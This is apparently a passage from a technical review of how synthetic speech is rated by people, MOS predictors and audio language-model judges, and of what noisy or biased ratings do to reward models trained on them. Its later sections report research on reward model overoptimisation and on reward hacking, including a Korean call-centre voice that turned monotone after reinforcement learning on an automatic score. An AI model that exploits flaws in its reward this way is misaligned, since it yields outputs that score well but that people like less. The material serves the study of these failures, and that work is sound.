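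Evidence from a search engine works differently, because the rater uses it to test the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also gave better results than using either alone.

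Raters who trust an AI assistant too much will miss the errors it misses. Popov and colleagues tested two automatic error detectors on the Russian translations. The detectors found 81% and 85% of the errors the conference raters marked, but only 33% and 44% of those the professionals marked. A rater who only confirmed either detector's list would miss more than half of what the professionals found. One of these detectors used GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

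Correcting an AI's work takes effort, so raters also have a reason to accept it as it stands. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-made annotations showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which reduced their workload. Written critiques could counter this by pointing raters to specific faults. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance, including critiques, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

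## Models that predict human scores, and how uncertain they are

Qualified raters with enough time are expensive, so many teams use a score predictor for most of their evaluations and consult people only occasionally. A typical predictor gives the same clip the same score every time, but that score can still be wrong.

### From sound to score

In *MOS-Bench*, Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024) tested a common design called SSL-MOS on many kinds of speech. It uses a large neural network called wav2vec 2.0 as an encoder, which turns a recording into a sequence of frames, each a list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. The encoder has already learned from a large amount of unrated speech by identifying hidden parts of recordings from the surrounding sound.

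A pooling step then averages the frames, so that clips of any length produce a list of the same size. An output layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. With frames *h*₁ to *h*_T, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the simplest version is

predicted MOS = *w* · (*h*₁ + … + *h*_T) / *T* + *b*

The training loss is the absolute difference between the predicted score and the clip's MOS, so a prediction of 3.6 for a clip with a MOS of 4.0 has a loss of 0.4. The program adjusts both the output layer and the encoder to reduce the average loss. Pretraining helps because rated speech is scarce. BVCC, the collection of clips from 187 systems, has only 4,974 training clips, with eight ratings each.

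Averaging the frames can understate the effect of a brief error. If one word in a ten-second clip has the wrong stress, most of the frames still represent good speech, but a listener may mark the whole clip down.

Some predictors also model individual raters. A clip's eight raters may all be harsh, and a model trained only on their average will learn that harshness as a property of the clip. Cooper describes two designs that add a component that models each rater's habits. One of them, LDNet, can either predict every known rater's score and average the results, or predict the score of a "virtual" rater whose ratings equal the mean, which gave better results.

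### Training on pairs and using language models as judges

A predictor can also learn from comparisons. The model gives each clip a score *u*, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability. If people preferred *x* to *y*, the loss is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))) )

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred clip scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Like a win rate, the scores don't show whether either clip is good.

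Developers can make such pairs from old MOS tests by comparing two scores from the same rater. Range-equalizing bias shifts both scores but usually keeps their order. Cooper reports that training on pairs made a predictor more robust to this bias, so researchers could combine datasets from separate tests.

An audio language model, which accepts sound as well as text, can judge clips by following written instructions. The prompt in *UniSRM* (2026) has the model give each of two clips a score out of 10 on four aspects: whether the words are right and intelligible, how closely the voice matches a sample, whether the expression is appropriate, and how natural and clean the audio is. The model explains each score, adds them up and names the better clip. In *GSRM* (2026), the system first extracts acoustic features from the recording so that the model can reason from measurements when it judges.

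Some judges are specially trained. For SpeechJudge, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate explanations from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, rewarding it for matching the human choice.

### How often predictors pick the clip people prefer

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 SpeechJudge pairs whose raters fully agreed. UTMOS, a popular MOS predictor, picked the clip the raters preferred 53.7% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best general model tested, did so 69.1% of the time. Two models that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves did better. A Bradley–Terry model reached 72.7%, and a judge that explains its choices reached 77.2%.

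A judge that always picked the better clip would still score below 100% on pairs where the raters fully agree. Full agreement usually means that two people gave the same answer, and both can be wrong. If each rater independently picks the better clip 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are right 64 / 68 = 94% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 94%.

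Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, tested newer models on 400 of the Chinese SpeechJudge pairs. They also collected 207 new pairs from four strong recent speech systems. Ten people judged each new pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with a majority of at least 7 to 3.

| Judge | 400 SpeechJudge pairs | 207 pairs from newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-Judge, the researchers' own model | 84.4% | 65.4% |
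| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

This test left out the English and mixed-language pairs, so SpeechJudge's 83.0% doesn't show an improvement on its earlier 77.2%. The ranking on the newer systems is also uncertain. With 207 pairs, the 95% interval around 65% is about ±6.5 percentage points, so the top four models could be equally good.

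The drop in accuracy on the newer systems is more important. A randomly chosen member of the human panel would match the majority at least 70% of the time, although this comparison favours the person because their own vote counts towards the majority. None of the five models reached 70%, even though the researchers had removed the pairs on which people were most divided.

### Ranking systems and judging single clips

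A predictor that is often wrong about single clips can still rank systems well, because random errors cancel when its scores are averaged over many clips. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of 100 clips has a random error of only 0.05. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a system's clips, such as a bias against its voice.

Song and colleagues calculated win rates for the four newer systems from REAL-Judge's choices and compared them with the human panel's. The two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.96 and ranked the systems in the same order. Two of the judge's win rates were within a percentage point of the panel's, but it underestimated Qwen3-TTS's by 14.6 points and overestimated OmniVoice's by 13.4.

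A high correlation is compatible with such errors because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. If a judge picks the right clip with probability *a* and its errors are random, a system with a true win rate of *w* gets a predicted win rate of

0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*w* − 0.5)

With *a* = 0.65, the judge's win rate for each system is only 30% as far from 50% as the true win rate. A system that people prefer 71% of the time would appear to win 56%, an error of 15 points, but the correlation between the judge's win rates and the true ones would still be perfect across systems. Random errors probably don't fully explain REAL-Judge's results, because it predicted 57.4% for a system with a true win rate of 56.7%, and random errors alone would have given about 52%.

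The comparison also covers only four systems, so a random ordering would be correct one time in 24. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.96 over four points runs from about 0 to 0.999. Song and colleagues suggest using the judge for screening before a listening test. Their results support that use better than they support quoting the judge's win rates.

The same gap between clips and systems appears in MOS predictors. On the full range of BVCC, UTMOS has a rank correlation with human scores of 0.90 for clips and 0.94 for systems, according to Elelu, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalMOS*. Both figures fall when the systems are close in quality. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, a competition for score predictors, used human ratings from Cooper and Yamagishi's tests of the best 46 and best 23 systems in BVCC:

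| Predictor | Systems in the test | Rank correlation, clips | Rank correlation, systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-MOS, the baseline | 46 | 0.509 | 0.745 |
| SSL-MOS, the baseline | 23 | 0.417 | 0.609 |
| Team T06 | 46 | 0.676 | 0.943 |
| Team T06 | 23 | 0.695 | 0.952 |

Two of the seven teams ranked the 46 systems almost perfectly, so telling good systems apart is possible. Most of the others did little or no better than the baseline. Systems that join recorded fragments chosen by a statistical model were especially hard to rank, perhaps because most of each clip is real human speech and the faults are in the joins.

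The baseline's scores were also off by about one point in the test of 46 systems, partly because of range-equalizing bias. The baseline was trained on ratings from the original test, where the same systems scored higher. No predictor can give a system a single score that is right for both tests.

### Noise, accent and pitch

A correlation doesn't show which faults a predictor detects. To find out, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues changed Japanese speech in controlled ways (*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, 2026). Fifteen native speakers scored the naturalness of all 656 clips, and the researchers ran six predictors on the same clips.

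Noise, clipping and heavy compression reduced the human MOS from 3.49 to between 1.12 and 2.24. Five of the six predictors ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as people did. The sixth, trained on eight pooled datasets, gave 3.76 to heavily compressed clips that people rated 1.43.

The researchers then used a speech synthesizer to swap high and low pitch in some phrases. In Japanese, a wrong pitch accent can change which word the listener hears.

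| Phrases with swapped accents | Human MOS | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 |

The fault halved the human score, a drop of 1.84 points, but changed none of the six predictors' scores by more than 0.1. None of the predictors had trained on Japanese speech, so one trained on Japanese ratings might do better. But researchers routinely use these models on languages missing from the training data, and a developer relying on them in this test would have missed the fault.

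The predictors' scores also varied with average pitch, which had almost no relation to the human scores across 20 natural speakers (a correlation of −0.06). Five predictors gave lower scores to higher voices, with correlations from −0.53 to −0.79. The sixth gave them higher scores, possibly because its training data included singing. A team that uses a predictor to compare a low voice with a high one could therefore mistake a difference in pitch for a difference in quality. Variation in pitch within a recording was related to people's scores but had little relation to any predictor's.

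### Loudness, length and wording

Audio language models have biases too. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six judges by changing one property of a clip at a time. For the five judges that can compare pairs, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted ties as half a win.

When Huo and colleagues made one clip 6 decibels louder, the five judge models chose it 58% of the time on average, and human listeners chose it 61% of the time. Extra volume doesn't make speech better, so the researchers call this a shortcut. But the judges' choices matched people's fairly well, so the problem lies in the comparison as much as in the judges. Experimenters match the volume of clips in listening tests, and they should do the same before using a judge model. Otherwise, a developer who used such a judge as a reward model could get speech that is louder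 but no better.

Length had a different effect than the paper's title suggests:

| Comparison | How often judges chose the longer or richer version |
|---|---|
| Concise sentence with added silence, against the same sentence without it | 41% |
| Concise sentence spoken twice, against the same sentence once | 46% |
| Richer wording with the same meaning, against the concise sentence | 71% |
| Richer wording, against the concise sentence padded to equal length | 70% |

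The judges favoured richer wording rather than longer audio. In one pair, the plainer version was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and the richer one was a fuller sentence about the name. Listeners chose the richer versions only 55% of the time, which may be due to chance. The judges' bias matters little when two speech systems read the same text, but it could distort a comparison of voice assistants that choose their own words.

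The judges also chose happy speech over neutral speech 53% of the time, while listeners chose it 41% of the time. The human figures are rough because 15 people judged only 60 different pairs, 12 of them for loudness.

Asking a judge for its reasons seldom reveals such biases. The explanations Huo and colleagues collected from *UniSRM*'s model never mentioned volume, even though volume affected its choices. Explanations from most judges used the same general words, such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever had changed. Song and colleagues trained REAL-Judge to tie each observation to a moment in the recording, which would let a person check it, but they measured only whether the judge chose the right clip, so its observations could still be wrong.

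### New languages and new systems

Predictors are least dependable for systems nobody has rated yet, which is where researchers most need them. The VoiceMOS competitions show how much a few ratings from the test being predicted can help. In 2022, teams received a small number of rated Mandarin clips, and the best predictor reached a correlation of 0.979 on other Mandarin clips. In 2023, teams had to predict scores for French synthetic speech, converted singing and noisy speech without any ratings from those tests. Huang and colleagues report that most teams did well on some of these and poorly on others.

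For *MOS-Bench*, Huang and colleagues trained SSL-MOS separately on seven datasets and tried each model on 12 test sets in six languages. A model trained on distorted phone and internet calls ranked French synthetic voices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.684. But it scored nearly all of them between 4 and 5, with a typical error of about 1.2 points, so a team could have used it to choose between the French voices but not to claim that any of them was good.

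Training on the most similar data didn't always give the best results. On test sets of synthetic speech and singing, a model trained on telephone calls came closer on average to the best available ranking than one trained on BVCC's synthetic voices. This was partly because the telephone set was about ten times larger. With equal numbers of clips, training on BVCC gave better rankings. Training on all seven datasets together also helped with unfamiliar speech.

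Predictors can fail on new systems even in English. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, had 200 people rate 20 speech systems released from 2022 to 2024 on four kinds of material. These are the rank correlations with the human MOS:

| Material | UTMOS | UTMOSv2, its successor | TTSDS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
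| YouTube speech | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Children's speech | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

With 20 systems, unrelated rankings would produce values this close to zero, so UTMOS gave no useful information about which system people would prefer on YouTube speech.

TTSDS2, the researchers' own method, doesn't learn from human ratings. It measures features such as pitch and speaking rate across a whole set of clips, then calculates how far their distribution is from that of real speech (*R*) and from that of noise (*N*). The score is 100 × *N* / (*R* + *N*), so a set that matches real speech exactly scores 100. The method avoids the biases of old ratings, but it assumes that typical speech is good speech, and it can't score a single clip. Minixhofer and colleagues say it can't replace listening tests.

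### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

Some of the gap between predictions and human scores comes from errors in the human scores. Suppose each rating is the sum of a true score, which is the average that infinitely many similar raters would give, and an independent error. If we scale the ratings so that their total variance is 1, the share that comes from true scores, *r*, is the reliability of a single rater, and the errors have a variance of 1 − *r*.

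Averaging *k* raters leaves the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3 and eight raters, *R* = 2.4 / 3.1, or about 0.77. This is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of eight.

A perfect predictor would return the true score itself. Its covariance with the measured average is *r*, because the errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

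highest expected correlation = *r* / √(*r* · (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)) = √*R*

For eight raters, that is √0.77, or about 0.88. A predictor can therefore agree with a panel more closely than a second panel of the same size would, because the second panel has random errors of its own.

| Raters per clip | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
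| 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

UTMOS's predictions have a correlation of 0.899 with the scores of individual BVCC clips, which have eight ratings each. This is above the example's ceiling of 0.88, so BVCC's raters must be somewhat more reliable than the example assumes. If the reliability of a single rater were 0.35, the ceiling would be 0.90 and UTMOS would have almost no room to improve. At 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.94. Without an estimate of reliability, you can't tell from a published correlation how much of the remaining error comes from the predictor.

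The ceiling also falls when the clips are closer in quality. If the true scores in the first example had a quarter of the variance and the errors stayed the same, eight raters would give a ceiling of 0.68. The ratings alone can therefore lower the correlation among the best systems, although the success of the top VoiceMOS teams shows that the baseline also had faults.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

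When a predictor gives a clip 3.8, "uncertainty" can refer to any of three things:

| | What it means | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among raters | Some people would give the clip a 2 and others a 5 | Nothing, if their tastes differ |
| Error in the measured mean | Another panel of eight would give a different average | More raters |
| The model's ignorance | The model has learned little about such clips | More relevant training data |

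Disagreement among raters and a predictor's error can vary independently. Raters may all give a Japanese clip with wrong accents a 2, so the spread is small, while a predictor that hasn't learned about accents gives it 3.5. Some predictors estimate the variance of people's scores as well as the mean. That variance describes how much raters disagree, so a low value doesn't mean that the predicted mean is accurate.

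Random error in the human ratings could account for roughly two thirds of the mean squared error of UTMOS on single BVCC clips. Individual scores in BVCC have a standard deviation of about 1.2. If single-rater reliability is 0.4, the random error in an average of eight scores has a variance of 0.6 × 1.2² / 8, or about 0.11, compared with a mean squared error of 0.165 for UTMOS.

### Prediction intervals

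Elelu and colleagues use split conformal prediction to put an interval around each predicted MOS. They set aside 497 of BVCC's training clips, train the predictor on the rest, and measure how far its predictions for the 497 clips are from the human scores. For a 95% interval, they find the value that about 95% of these errors stay below, then add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. They cut off any part of the interval below 1 or above 5.

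If a new clip comes from the same source as the 497 clips with known errors, its error is equally likely to take any of the 498 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The chance that it is no larger than the 474th smallest known error is therefore at least 474 / 498, or just over 95%. This guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor gets wider intervals.

With the better of the two encoders Elelu and colleagues tried, the intervals contained close to the target share of test clips, but with the weaker one, the 99% intervals contained too few. The intervals are probably too wide to tell good systems apart on individual clips. The better predictor's mean squared error was about 0.23. If its errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval is about ±0.94, or nearly two points wide on a scale that spans four.

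Every clip gets an interval of the same width, except where the scale ends and cuts it off, so the width can't show which predictions are least trustworthy. The 95% coverage is also an average over all clips, so the intervals could contain the human score for 99% of clean clips but only 80% of noisy ones.

If the new clips come from a different source, the counting argument no longer applies. For example, if the predictor's errors were twice as large in an unfamiliar language, an interval of ±0.94 would cover only about 67% of clips. If the predictor instead scored every clip one point too high, with the same random error as before, coverage would be about 45%. Users couldn't detect either problem from the output, because the interval's width was fixed on the old clips. Elelu and colleagues tested only on BVCC, so their results don't show how large the problem is in practice.

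Delgado, Brendel and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment with Confidence Intervals*, measured a drop of this kind with another method. They trained 50 small models to compare degraded audio with the original and estimate a score from 0 to 100. Each model was trained on a different random resample of the same rated clips. When the models disagree, the prediction depends heavily on which clips were in the training set.

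The researchers then rescaled the 50 scores to match the average and spread of human raters' scores, and treated the models as artificial listeners. To imitate a panel of 20 people, the program draws 20 scores at random and averages them. It repeats this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

| Material | Coverage of 95% intervals before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
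| Three parts of the training database | 28–31% | 69–82% |
| ODAQ, a separate audio quality test | 34% | 47% |
| Three tests of an audio codec | 14–22% | 33–43% |

Even on the training database, the intervals missed far more than 5% of the scores, which may be because of how they are built. After rescaling, the spread of the 50 models represents the spread among raters, so the interval measures how much an average would vary between panels. It barely accounts for the predictor's error in estimating that average. That error grows on unfamiliar material, and coverage falls further.

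One advantage of the ensemble over a fixed conformal interval is that the width of its intervals varies from clip to clip. Delgado and colleagues suggest using this width to decide which clips people should rate. They don't report how wide the intervals are, and they say the method can't yet replace significance tests between systems.

### Correcting predictions with a few human ratings

A team that can afford some human ratings doesn't have to choose between a small listening test and a large set of doubtful predictions. A method called prediction-powered inference combines them. The team runs the predictor on all its clips, has people rate a random sample, and uses the sample to measure the predictor's average error:

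corrected average = average prediction for all clips + average of (human score − prediction) for the rated clips

Suppose a predictor gives 10,000 clips an average score of 4.1. People rate 200 of them, and their scores average 0.3 points below the predictions for the same clips. The corrected average is 3.8.

The correction also has a standard error. If *N* is the number of unrated clips, *n* the number of rated ones, and the two sets are separate, then

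standard error ≈ √( variance of predictions / *N* + variance of (human score − prediction) / *n* )

Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the predictions 0.8, and the differences between the two 0.5. The 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.9 / √200, or about 0.064. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.036. The team would need human ratings for about 620 clips to match that without the predictions.

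The corrected average will be right, apart from random error, even if the predictor is badly biased or was never trained on the language of the clips, because people have measured the bias on the same kind of clip. This requires the rated clips to be a random sample. If the team rates only clips that sound interesting, the correction will be wrong for the others. As in any listening test, the result is also less certain than the formula suggests when each rater scores many clips.

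A poor predictor can make the estimate worse. If its scores were unrelated to people's, the differences would vary more than the human scores do, and the standard error in the example would rise to about 0.085. Teams can avoid this by multiplying the predictions in both parts of the formula by a weight estimated from the rated clips. The weight falls towards zero when the predictions don't help.

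To compare systems, a team needs a random sample of human-rated outputs from each one. In Takagi and colleagues' accent test, UTMOS gave 3.44 to speech with correct accents and 3.47 to speech with mostly wrong ones, while people gave 4.00 and 2.16. A single correction, averaged over both, would lower each prediction by about 0.4 and leave them practically tied. Separate corrections would add 0.56 to the first and subtract 1.31 from the second, recovering the difference people heard.

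## What unreliable ratings do to a model trained on them

A score predictor that misjudges some outputs can still help a team estimate a system's average quality, especially if people check a random sample. Errors do more harm when the predictor is used as a reward model, because the system learns to produce whatever scores well.

### How a wrong label changes a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs, *x* and *y*, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as score predictors. The gap Δ between the scores of *x* and *y* determines P, the predicted probability that a rater prefers *x*. The loss is −log(P) if the rater chose *x* and −log(1 − P) if the rater chose *y*. Each choice of *x* pushes Δ up in proportion to 1 − P, and each choice of *y* pushes it down in proportion to P.

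Suppose people prefer *x* to *y* 90% of the time and the model has learned the right gap between their scores, 2.2. A label for *x* has a loss of 0.11 and raises the gap with a gradient of size 0.1, while a label for *y* has a loss of 2.3 and lowers it with a gradient of size 0.9. One label for *y* therefore cancels nine for *x*, and the gap stays at 2.2 as long as one label in ten favours *y*.

Now suppose 20% of labels flip at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. Then *x* gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. The gap shrinks until P is also 74%, at Δ = log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05.

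| True preference for *x* | Share of labels after 20% flip | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the better output still scores higher, as it would with any flip rate below 50%. But the learned score gaps shrink most for strong preferences, because no output can be preferred in more than 80% of the labels. The gap for a pair can't exceed log 4, or 1.39, so the model underestimates how much worse people find an answer that nearly everyone rejects.

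Random flips also increase the number of judgements needed to detect small differences. If they make a 55% preference show up as 53%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,180 independent judgements instead of 780.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version of this result. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited comparisons ranks outputs by their true average value.

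### Errors that raters share

More data doesn't correct a mistake that raters share. Suppose raters who can't decide between two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

The standard error of this bonus is about 0.20 with 100 such pairs and about 0.02 with 10,000. The extra ratings make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the correct bonus, which is zero. If the model adds the bonus to every longer answer, it will rank a padded answer above any shorter one whose lead in quality is less than 0.41, including shorter answers that up to 60% of people would prefer if length had no influence.

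### Pooling different tastes

A reward model can also learn a misleading ranking from people who make no errors at all. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts B first:

| Comparison | Actual share for the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
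|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

This happens because the fitted scores rank answers by their average share of wins. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%. A averages 60% and C averages 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training always ranks answers this way if every pair is equally likely to come up, which matches a voting rule called the Borda count.

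Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Adding C changed the winner even though nobody prefers C to B. A developer's ranking can therefore depend on which weak answers are in the data.

Raters could exploit this. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who know how developers will use their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

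B isn't necessarily a bad choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Whether B is better depends on how strongly people feel, and comparisons that record only the winner don't show this. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families.

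Suppose 20% of users gain 10 points from this information and the other 80% lose 1 point. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the ratings are against including it, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Why training magnifies errors

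Training searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The simplest form of search is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the quality of the outputs and the reward model's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but half of that is error. The chosen output is still about 1.8 points better than average, though a perfect reward model would have found one 2.5 points better than average.

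Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that earns it an enormous score. A test of the reward model on a few hundred pairs will probably miss the trick. A best-of-10 search will select such an output 1% of the time, a best-of-1,000 search 63% of the time, and a best-of-5,000 search more than 99% of the time. Searching through more outputs therefore makes the results worse. The trick may be a persuasive tone, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

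Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

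The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, it followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the search has moved the outputs away from the system's usual ones. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β. The researchers chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

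The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no rater errors. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even with perfectly consistent ratings, because a reward model learns from a limited number of examples and must extrapolate to the rest. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall in true quality, because with such errors true quality keeps rising with the score, as in the best-of-100 example.

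More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

### How much more data can help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average improvement can't exceed

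*s* · √(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons appears inside a logarithm because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as *N* grows.

If the gain grows as √log *M*, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 11%. The formula also suggests that *K*, which measures how far to train, should grow roughly as fast as log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes some of the data, and a larger one adds a risk of over-optimisation without raising the limit.

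To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, using prompts from Arena. The square-root-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added noise to the labels.

However, that noise was random and followed the Bradley–Terry model. The result fits the example of randomly flipped labels, which shrink the gaps but keep the order. It doesn't cover raters who all favour longer answers. In that case, more data improves the score for raters' approval, which includes their preference for length.

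Developers can't avoid over-optimisation by doing without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train a system directly on the rated pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones and found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

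### Clearer speech that listeners liked less

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean voice for call centres that its developers tried to improve by training it on an automatic score. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same text and favours those with higher rewards.

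The reward had two parts. One rose as a speech recognizer's transcript of the clip contained fewer wrong characters, and the other was a likelihood score. Neither measured prosody, which covers pitch, rhythm and phrasing.

To evaluate the results, 27 people compared anonymous pairs of clips and chose the one with the more natural pitch and flow, or called a tie. The researchers turned the 596 votes into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess:

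| Version | Wrong characters | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| Trained on transcription and likelihood | 2.20% | 754 |
| Trained on both, plus similarity to the target speaker | 42.63% | 879 |

Training reduced the error rate by about a quarter, but the voice became nearly monotone. The original voice was rated 396 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would choose it about 91% of the time. Each of the nine rated systems took part in about 130 comparisons on average, so the exact figure is uncertain, but chance can hardly explain a gap this large. The reward combined transcription and likelihood, so it is unclear from this result which of the two flattened the speech.

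Adding a reward for similarity to the speaker was meant to fix the monotony. It raised similarity scores, but the system often failed to stop at the end of a sentence and produced very long clips. Shin and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the reward rather than the training method.

MOS predictors, which this reward did not use, can have the same weakness. In Takagi and colleagues' test, the scores from six predictors barely changed when Japanese speech had the wrong pitch accents. Training a system to raise any of those scores would do little to teach it the right accents.

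Other projects combine several rewards more deliberately. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses one reward for a speaking style close to expert demonstrations and another for pronunciation, so that the system can't raise its total by sacrificing either. *UniSRM* rewards its judge for comparing clips correctly on each separate aspect as well as for naming the right winner. With a reward only for naming the winner, the judge's accuracy on whether the clips had the right words fell from 83.5% to 76.9%, while its overall accuracy barely changed. With both rewards, its accuracy was 83.3% on the words and 65.1% overall.

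### A reward model that did improve speech

An imperfect reward model can still be useful. The SpeechJudge model picks the clip people prefer 77.2% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues used it to train a new speech system. Speech researchers then compared the results with the system's earlier output on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Training signal | Clips with the right words | Naturalness compared with before (CMOS) |
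|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0 |
| Existing pairs chosen for intelligibility | 87% | +0.18 ± 0.07 |
| Human choices from SpeechJudge | 91% | +0.16 ± 0.08 |
| The same intelligibility pairs, relabelled by the reward model | 91% | +0.21 ± 0.12 |
| New outputs scored by the reward model during training | 90% | +0.25 ± 0.09 |

All four methods made the speech more natural, even with a reward model that is wrong about nearly a quarter of pairs. But it isn't clear that the reward model made much difference. Training on pairs about intelligibility produced an improvement of 0.18 without it, and the intervals overlap. The table gives only one result per method, so we can't tell from it whether longer training would have made the speech worse.

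Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes mistakenly chose a clean but robotic clip over a lively one with slight noise, or a flat reading over an expressive one with small pronunciation errors. It also sometimes marked down emotional speech as unnatural. A system that learned to exploit these mistakes would produce cleaner and flatter speech, much like the voice in Shin and colleagues' study.

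The reward also becomes less informative as speech improves. Zhang and colleagues recorded two voice actors reading 250 sentences each and made synthetic copies with a strong commercial system. Their Bradley–Terry reward model rated the human recording higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and the main SpeechJudge model did so 62.4% of the time. Listeners did not compare these pairs, so some of the copies may have sounded as good as the recordings. If people can hear a difference, though, training a system with the Bradley–Terry model could not remove it.

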